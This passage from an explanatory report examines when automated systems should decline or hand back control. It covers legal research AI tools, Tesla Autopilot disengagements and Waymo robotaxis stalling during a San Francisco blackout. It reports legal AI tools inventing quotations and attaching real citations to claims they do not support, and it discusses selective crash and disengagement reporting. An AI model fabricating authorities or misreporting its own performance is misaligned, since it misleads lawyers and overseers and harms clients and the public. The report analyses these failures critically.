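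LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and it defended its promise by saying that it applied to "linked" citations. When Lexis+ AI can't match a citation to the company's database, it displays the citation without a link. Omitting the link is a kind of partial abstention, because the tool still gives an answer but doesn't confirm the source.

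A link shows that a case exists, but not that the case supports the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that, by the narrow definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.

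(The company's doubts about the study didn't stop it from using the results. LexisNexis advertised that its product gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.)

### What a refusal costs and what a false citation costs

When a tool declines a question, the lawyer has to research it in the usual way. A false answer is worse even if the lawyer catches it, because checking it takes additional time. If the lawyer doesn't catch it, the client may suffer.

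In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, had a staff member use CoCounsel, by then a Westlaw product, to draft a brief appealing John Farris's sentence. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real authorities but attributed three invented quotations to them, and it described one decision as reversing a sentencing increase that the court had upheld. The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal, and referred the matter for possible discipline. They also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, which delayed Farris's appeal.

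How much worse a false answer is than a refusal depends on how reliably the lawyer checks answers. Suppose research takes an hour without the tool and checking an answer takes 20 minutes. Compared with a refusal, an accurate answer then saves 40 minutes, and a false answer that the lawyer catches wastes 20. If the lawyer catches every error, the tool should answer whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. All three legal tools exceeded that threshold on average, with more than half of their complete answers accurate.

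Now suppose the lawyer misses one false answer in ten, and each miss does harm equivalent to losing 100 hours, counting lost fees, new briefs and damage to the client. The average loss from a false answer is then about 11 hours, as much as from 11 refusals. Under the penalty rule used for language-model benchmarks, the tool should answer only when it is at least 94% likely to be right. Even for Lexis+ AI, only 79% of complete answers were accurate. A tool should therefore decline far more often for hurried lawyers than for careful ones, but the company that sets the threshold doesn't know which kind of lawyer is using it.

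Ask Practical Law AI declines more often than Lexis+ AI but produces as many false answers for the lawyer to catch. Under these assumptions, a lawyer who catches every error saves about 8 hours per 100 questions with Ask Practical Law AI, compared with 38 with Lexis+ AI and 17 with Westlaw. Westlaw's advantage over Ask Practical Law AI may be smaller than this, because its longer answers take longer to check. If each Westlaw answer took 40 minutes to check, the tool would save no time.

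Real citations attached to the wrong claims are especially easy to miss, because the lawyer has to read the source and compare it with the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes grading each important claim by whether the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. A tool that withheld only invented cases would still make these errors.

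### Newer tests

The 2024 figures describe products that have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. But newer language models do not necessarily make fewer errors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently.

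Vals AI's *VLAIR* (July 2025), an independent test, counted missing answers separately. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing which product or group of human lawyers had written each answer. Vals AI later dropped one question because of an error.

| Product | No response because of a technical fault | Could not find the right sources |
|---|---|---|
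| Alexi | 0 | 2 |
| Counsel Stack | 4 | 0 |
| Midpage | 3 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 8 |

Even Midpage, which left the most questions unanswered, had a coverage of about 94%. When the products responded, they scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. We can't subtract these scores from 100% to get a selective risk, because graders awarded up to three points per answer. An average of 80% could mean that a fifth of the answers were worthless, or that most had small flaws.

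The grading also gave little reason to abstain, since no response and a substantively wrong response both scored zero. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment or law, answered from memory anyway, and earned partial credit. On a question about campaign contributions, it only told the user where to look. The graders still gave it half a point on average, which Vals AI could not explain.

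The largest vendors are missing from the results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. Letting vendors withdraw can bias a comparison in the same way as letting a system decline its hardest cases, because vendors with poor results have the most reason to withdraw.

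Court records offer some evidence about the missing products. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of several filings conceded relying on one of Westlaw's AI tools for legal propositions without checking them. These records don't provide error rates, because nobody knows how many filings relied on such tools without a problem or how many errors went unnoticed.

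### What the vendors claim now

LexisNexis has softened its wording. When it released a second version of Lexis+ AI in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection", but still called all linked citations hallucination-free. In May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) promoted ways the product "reduces" the risk of hallucination, and described its citations as real, verifiable and linked. By August, LexisNexis (2025) was advising users to trust only linked citations and to vet each one before using it.

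Thomson Reuters now markets CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which suggests a high standard of care but does not specify an error rate. It has also built its own benchmark, CoCoBench. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), written for the company, reports that lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, and the reviewers preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

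Alexander agrees with the company's critics that a real case cited for the wrong claim can be more dangerous than an invented one, and CoCoBench checks for both. But the announcement does not report how many of the 50 answers contained either error, or whether CoCounsel declined any of the work. A lawyer would need to know both to decide how carefully to check CoCounsel's output.

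## Driver assistance: handing control back before a crash

When a car's software hands back control at highway speed, the driver may have a second or less to take over, whereas a lawyer whose research tool declines a question can still look up the answer that afternoon.

### Who takes over at each level

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation in numbered levels. They differ mainly in who has to cope when the software can't.

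Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 *driver assistance* system. It combines cruise control that adjusts to the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and may have to take over with little or no notice.

At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the software does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person can stop monitoring it. But they must stay in the driver's seat as what the California Department of Motor Vehicles calls a "fallback-ready user", someone who is able to drive and will respond to a request to intervene or to an obvious failure.

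*Driverless* operation, at Level 4 or 5, requires no such person, so the people inside are only passengers. If the software can't continue, it has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

Abstention should do the least harm at Level 2 if the driver is watching the road, as that level requires. A Level 3 system has to call back a driver whose attention may be elsewhere. The US investigation of Autopilot found that Level 2 drivers' attention may be elsewhere too.

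### Less than a second before impact

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened the investigation in August 2021 over eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier emergency. The agency later dropped one crash and added six. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in these sixteen crashes, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

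A driver can do little with one second of warning. A car at 65 mph travels 29 meters in that time, but it needs about 53 meters to stop under hard braking (8 meters per second squared). If Autopilot disengaged one second before reaching a parked fire engine and the driver braked instantly, the car would still hit it at about 44 mph. At 65 mph, the car covers 53 meters in 1.8 seconds, so a driver who took 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and reach the brake would need at least 3.3 seconds of warning to stop in time.

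NHTSA reported no evidence that the software switches itself off to keep crashes off its record, though the timing raises that suspicion. A collision warning went off in most of the sixteen crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, so the cars had often detected the obstacle, but far too late to avoid the crash.

In the crashes with video, the drivers could have seen the emergency scene an average of eight seconds before impact. Yet in the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' sensors. Nine had received no alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine had received none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. They were apparently doing what the monitoring system required, but it checked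 their hands and not whether they were watching the road.

The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report, sets aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It divides the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
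- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detailed figures for the first group. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes: at least five seconds in 59, and under two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 crashes where they could determine the driver's response, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

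A longer warning would probably have helped these drivers. But the more basic problem was that Autopilot kept driving in situations it could not handle, and the drivers who were supposed to catch its mistakes had stopped looking for them. Radiologists and lawyers who check a usually reliable system can also stop looking for mistakes, but they can at least take longer over a case.

The accidental switch-offs are a different failure. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control kept the car moving. The driver then had to steer but apparently didn't know it. Of 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. In the competing systems that the agency tested, lane centering paused when the driver steered and then resumed by itself.

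In the slippery-road crashes, Autopilot was operating in conditions where Tesla advised against using it, so it would have been better for the system to decline much earlier. A newer investigation of Tesla concerns a similar problem with poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) advanced it to a later stage to examine how well Tesla's updated software detects that visibility has deteriorated and how it warns the driver.

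### The recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had made with Autopilot, to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role. Despite this misuse, the agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little.

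On the same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the fix and notes that part of the fix required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the software fix by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether their drivers pay more attention.

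### Five seconds or thirty

If the software hands control back to the driver just before a crash, somebody has to decide whether the crash counts against the system. The usual method is an *attribution window*, under which the crash counts if the system was on at any point within a set time before impact.

Tesla counts a crash under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more ambitious driver-assistance system, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. The safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes the company's explanation that this "accounts for the time required for drivers to recognize potential hazards" and take control. The window also includes crashes in which the system aborts on its own, according to Tesla's wording in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Tesla's *Safety Score*, which rates customers'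 own driving, also treats the five seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off as part of the time it was on.

Federal crash reporting covers crashes in which the driver-assistance system was active within the preceding 30 seconds, as The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver Assist Systems* explains. NHTSA set the rule in a 2021 order, and the current version dates from June 2025. Not every crash within the window is reportable. MalaysiaNow's *Tesla driver-assistance involved in 273 US crashes, says report* lists the original conditions for driver-assistance systems: a death, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment, or an injury to a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

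Under either window, a crash would still count against Autopilot if it switched off one second before impact. The choice of window matters a great deal for crashes with a longer gap between switching off and impact. Suppose a system switched off before each of ten crashes, with gaps of 0.6, 0.9, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, 28 and 45 seconds.

| A crash counts against the system if the system was on | System crashes | Driver crashes |
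|---|---|---|
| At the moment of impact | 0 | 10 |
| Within 5 seconds of impact | 4 | 6 |
| Within 30 seconds of impact | 9 | 1 |

With the first rule, the manufacturer could truthfully report that no car had crashed while its system was driving.

The window can also change the crash count for manual driving. Tesla compares Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas, and a crash that falls outside the window presumably counts as manual. Say the system and unaided drivers each covered ten million miles, and the drivers had 11 crashes that had nothing to do with the system. With the five-second window, the totals are 4 for the system and 17 for the drivers, so the system looks more than four times as safe. With the 30-second window, they are 9 and 12, and most of the advantage disappears.

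In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the crash to a diagnostic check that mistook a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. The software shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The abstention was unnecessary, and it caused the crash. Because the system was off at impact, the strictest rule, which counts only crashes with the system on, would leave this one out.

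A long window has the opposite fault, because it includes crashes that the system had no part in. We can estimate how many. If drivers switch a system off a million times and then drive at 60 mph, they cover 500,000 miles in the first 30 seconds after each switch-off. If ordinary driving produces one crash every 500,000 miles, about one crash would fall in the window by coincidence. With a five-second window, the expected number is 0.17. (Drivers often switch a system off because the road is getting harder, so the true numbers may be higher.)

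An analyst can subtract an estimate like this from a 30-second count. A five-second count is harder to correct because the report doesn't show how many crashes happened at six or ten seconds. In the accidental switch-offs that NHTSA examined in detail, the 12 crashes that didn't happen within five seconds would presumably be missing from a five-second count that started when Autosteer switched off. If a manufacturer published the time between switch-off and crash for each case, readers could choose their own window.

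However wide the window is, the count leaves out crashes the company doesn't know about. NHTSA found that Tesla largely received automatic data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes reported to police. Tesla also missed some severe crashes because the car had no cell coverage or the impact had damaged its antenna.

### California's disengagement reports

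From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each handover, which its rules called a *disengagement*. According to the California State Assembly, a disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode was switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, it meant switching off the technology for the safety of the occupants or the public.

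California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the last annual release before the rules changed, covers more than nine million test miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025. The DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

There are several reasons not to compare companies' disengagement figures. One company may test on quiet suburban roads and another in a crowded city center, and the second will have more disengagements even if its software is better. Companies can also give their test drivers different instructions about when to step in, and each company judges for itself whether safety "required" a particular intervention. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old reports as including precautionary and routine interventions, which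 is much broader than the definition suggests.

The reports also left out simulations, private roads, tests in other states, and systems below Level 3 such as Autopilot. They did not cover cars operating under a commercial deployment permit either, so a company could stop reporting disengagements for a service just as it began to carry paying passengers in large numbers. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

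A low disengagement rate looks good, which gives a company a reason to discourage its test drivers from intervening. Suppose a driver feels uneasy 100 times in 50,000 miles, and the car would have crashed without intervention on two of those occasions. A driver who takes over every time records one disengagement per 500 miles and no crashes. Another driver waits to see whether the car will correct itself and takes over only ten times, so the rate falls to one per 5,000 miles and looks ten times better. But if the second driver reacts too late on one of the two dangerous occasions, the car has a crash that the first driver would have prevented.

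Language-model benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" create the same incentive. The disengagement count also combined abstentions with errors that somebody caught. It rose by one when the software detected a situation it couldn't handle and requested a takeover, and also when the software was confidently steering towards a wall until the test driver grabbed the wheel.

To tell how many interventions were needed, a company can replay each one in a simulator and see what the car would have done. This is the driving equivalent of a forced answer. The replays are useful evidence, but their accuracy depends on how realistically the simulator models other road users, who might have reacted differently if the car had carried on.

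### What companies report since April 2026

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and abolished the disengagement reports. The replacements cover four kinds of data:

| Data | Definition | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the software from driving reliably for a sustained period, and the test driver takes over in response | Companies testing with a driver, and commercial operators |
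| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Companies testing without a driver, and commercial operators |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Companies testing with or without a driver |
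| Miles traveled | Total distance in autonomous mode on public roads | All of the above |

The California DMV requires companies to report a system failure even if a simulation predicts a favorable outcome, so they can't use simulations to lower the count. They must give the time, place and cause of each failure in language a non-technical reader can understand. Reports for test vehicles are monthly.

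The California DMV's main reason for the change was that disengagements often happened for routine or discretionary reasons and revealed little about safety. In this it accepted the industry's argument. The department records that companies collectively opposed its earlier plan to expand disengagement reporting. They argued that disengagements were the available measure least directly connected with safety, and that reporting every routine switch-off would be burdensome.

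Companies also won changes to the braking reports. The department dropped a requirement to describe everything that contributed to each event and what the company had done about it. It also changed the threshold and excluded roads with speed limits below 35 mph. It reasoned that counting harmless maneuvers could mislead the public, and that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads. The speed limit cutoff leaves out many city streets, where a car that brakes for no reason can still cause a rear-end collision.

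The law firm blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules' reporting duties overlap with federal ones. It adds that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action against the rules, which also allow driverless heavy trucks, and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

The new definition of a system failure should make test drivers less reluctant to intervene, because a purely precautionary takeover no longer counts. But it may leave out the most informative cases. Suppose every component is working, the software misjudges a gap in traffic, and the test driver takes over just in time. Safety required that intervention, so the old rules would have counted it as a disengagement. The new rules count it only if the misjudgment is a "malfunction", and the company is the first to decide whether it is. The department can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor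 data from before a reported failure, which helps it check reported cases but not find unreported ones.

Including commercial services is a clear improvement, since they now do most of the driving. The mileage figures also make it possible to calculate a rate per mile, although that rate still depends on which roads the cars use.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others later. For test vehicles, the four new reporting duties begin 120 days after the effective date. If the regulations took effect the day they were adopted, those duties began on August 26, 2026. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law.

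Crash reports are still mandatory, and California now requires them in the federal format for commercial services as well as tests. The state will keep the June 2025 version of the federal requirements even if the federal government repeals them.

The immobilization reports may add the most new information. Companies must state how many minutes the car was stuck, what they did to move it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railroad tracks. The California State Assembly notes that until now, the department knew about such incidents, including those during San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, only from social media and news reports.

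## Robotaxis: stopping in the road to ask for help

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and Fortune reported that other drivers had to swerve around them. The stopped taxis had no drivers to move them, so they and anyone stuck behind them had to wait for help.

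### How the cars got stuck

Waymo (2026) explained the stops in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state. They came about in four steps:

1. A car that meets a dark signal treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.
2. In some cases, the car also sends a request to *remote assistance*, a team of people who answer questions from the cars, to confirm that it is safe to go.
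3. The car stays where it is until somebody answers, which usually happens promptly.
4. That evening, requests arrived faster than the team could answer them, so cars stood at intersections for longer and longer.

Remote workers advise the car but don't drive it. About 70 of them are on duty at any time for some 3,000 Waymo cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

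Remote workers can also give wrong answers. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that stopped near a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were on. The car was right to stop, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The order of events in San Francisco comes from Waymo's filing, the city's reply (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026), and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit describes in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

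| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, and it starts recalling some cars |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo then blocks |
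| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo about a car blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

### What 7,000 crossings leave out

A few days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) stated that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The post acknowledged a backlog of requests and some delays but didn't give the number of requests, how long the cars waited, or how many blocked a road.

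Without those figures, readers can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000. The 7,000 may also include cars that waited ten minutes at an intersection before somebody told them to go, since they did eventually cross.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a state hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

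If all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, up to 23% of the crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The true share is lower, because Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo also doubts that every car on the list needed help. But the count excludes waits under two minutes, and a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one.

Even this partial disclosure caused confusion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops, which involved at most 829 cars.

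Waymo still hasn't published the number of requests. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Coverage, meaning the share of difficult situations that the cars handle alone, is therefore unknown for the whole industry.

California's new immobilization reports may not fill the gap. They cover cars that need someone to retrieve or drive them, so they would presumably leave out the 96% of stops that ended with the car driving on.

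### Why the requests arrived together

A company can staff a remote-assistance team for an average day because requests from different cars usually have unrelated causes. One car meets a delivery truck and another a closed lane, so the total number of requests stays fairly steady. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

A made-up fleet shows how quickly this can overwhelm a team. Suppose a company has 400 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every 40 minutes of driving, so the team receives about ten requests per minute, half of what it can handle. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once every 600 minutes. At any moment, about ten cars are stopped, each for about a minute.

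Then the power fails, and each car needs help after only ten minutes of driving. At first, 40 requests arrive per minute and the team answers 20, so the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog levels off once half the fleet, 200 cars, is stopped. Each car then waits ten minutes for help. The cars need help four times as often as usual, but 20 times as many of them are blocking the road.

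This would barely show in annual averages. A five-hour power failure once a year would raise the year's requests by less than 0.1% and the average wait by less than a second.

Better software could make the next power cut worse. Suppose the cars improve until they need help half as often on normal days, so the company halves its team. If they still need help every ten minutes in a blackout, 300 cars will end up stopped for 30 minutes each.

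This calculation ignores some problems of real traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might require freeing particular cars first. Smith suspects that companies also lack good systems for sorting requests by urgency, which could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

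### Who waited behind the cars

The outage also led to about 40% more calls to the city's 911 operators than on an average day, and 58% more to the fire department. The cars therefore blocked the roads when doing so was especially dangerous.

SFMTA, the city's transport agency, lists three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. An ambulance on its way to a call encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. The first crew reached a building fire near Grant Avenue within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit on the way.

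The company's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 mentioned blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports were most frequent after Waymo suspended its service, because a company can stop accepting passengers immediately but still has to clear its cars from the streets.

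The agency thinks these numbers are far too low, since staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to record what blocked them. It also concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. The three fire department cases are stronger evidence, because each ties a particular car to a particular response. SFMTA doesn't mention any resulting injury in its filing, but it also doesn't say what happened to the patient who waited for the ambulance.

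### What the crash comparison can measure

Waymo's main evidence that its cars are safe is a comparison with human drivers. The latest version, published in September 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

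Waymo counts its cars' crashes per mile driven without a human behind the wheel and compares that rate with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo updates the data on the same schedule as federal crash reporting.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. A gap this large is very unlikely to be luck, but it applies only to the driving Waymo's cars do, which is exclusively on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

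An earlier study, which Waymo summarizes, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The cars' caution there seems to work on ordinary days.

The comparison can capture some of the harm from stopping. If a driver rear-ends a stationary Waymo and somebody is hurt, the crash counts, even if that driver was to blame. If a car swerving around the Waymo collides with another car, the crash would probably count only if somebody connected it with the Waymo.

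An ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, a blocked bus and a dispatcher on hold aren't crashes, so they don't count toward the crash rate. Because the rate is per mile, a car that stands still for an hour also adds nothing to the denominator. Declined cases are left out in the same way when a classifier's accuracy is measured only on the images it answered.

A fleet could lower its crash rate by stopping whenever driving became difficult. That probably explains little of an 82% reduction, since Waymo completes tens of thousands of trips a day in California. But an outsider can't check this without knowing how often the cars stop and send a request for help.

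The known harm from stopped cars is much smaller than 841 injury crashes. But the company could keep nearly all of that benefit and prevent most of the blockages, for instance by answering requests faster or having cars wait outside the traffic lane.

### Where a car may stop

A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. Under a loose reading of California's definition, a car in the middle of an intersection meets this requirement if it is stable and stopped.

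Smith argues that this is too lenient, and has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition in SAE's levels of automation. Smith would classify a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a real minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. A car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not is arguably only Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

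The classification matters because a Waymo has no such person on board. If the car depends on someone to get it out of the road, that person is a remote worker, so its safety depends on having enough remote workers available. It made no difference to the ambulance crew whether the car in front had ended its trip or was waiting for permission to resume it. Waymo could still answer that a car waiting for confirmation has only paused, and that nearly all the cars did drive on by themselves.

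Philip Koopman, whose work on Tesla's crash data was discussed earlier, blamed Waymo's management more than its software. He told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

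The timeline largely supports this. Waymo had known about dark traffic signals for five hours before the requests surged, and it took another 55 minutes to suspend the service. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a company manager told a city hearing that Waymo didn't pause service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. But it could have stopped accepting new riders while it finished the trips in progress.

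There had also been warnings. SFMTA describes an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. But Waymo's cars had coped with smaller outages, and the utility underestimated how long restoring power would take.

Waymo defends the stops themselves as a precaution against entering an intersection when the car shouldn't. A stationary car can usually do less damage than one that guesses wrong in cross traffic. But longer waits do more harm, and Chow's rule can be used to work out when the car should stop waiting. Suppose that crossing without confirmation carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, and that a crash is as bad as blocking a lane for 50,000 minutes. Crossing then does as much harm, on average, as blocking the lane for five minutes. If remote workers never make mistakes, the car should wait when it can expect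 an answer within five minutes, and otherwise cross. In the made-up fleet, an answer takes one minute on a normal day and ten in the blackout, so the car should wait on a normal day but not in the blackout.

A car can also pull over instead of guessing or blocking the lane. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically do this if they can't reach a remote worker in time. On the night of the outage, Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, so at least some of the cars could have done so earlier.

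Declining a trip before it starts is safer still. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross, on a street with a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled its fleet and, according to NHTSA's recall report, restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A car that stays off such a road avoids both stopping in traffic and driving into the water.

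### Changes since the outage

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo director said at the city hearing in March that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

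This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a safety check. Whether that is wise depends on how often remote workers had told a car to keep waiting. If they nearly always confirmed that it could go, the check caused delays and added little safety. Waymo hasn't published that figure, which would be the equivalent of a classifier's score when it is forced to answer the cases it would have declined.

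Waymo apologized at the hearing and said it had given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and begun to sort problems by priority. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to make public the number, length and location of stops. Since July 2026, California has required driverless-car companies to maintain an emergency phone line for officials and a two-way voice link in each car, according to the California Legislature.

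Similar blockages have continued elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local media reports that in late May a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that in June an officer had to move another Waymo out of the way of crews heading to a gas explosion.

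On July 8, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions and called the cars' inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". According to the letter, some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others had driven into active emergency scenes because they failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Making the cars stop less often might reduce the blocking but cause more cars to drive into emergency scenes.

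NHTSA summoned the developers to meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. By mid-July it had not opened a formal safety investigation into the issue, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

Four days before the letter, traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks had stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. The cause differed from December's, but again many cars had the same problem in the same place.

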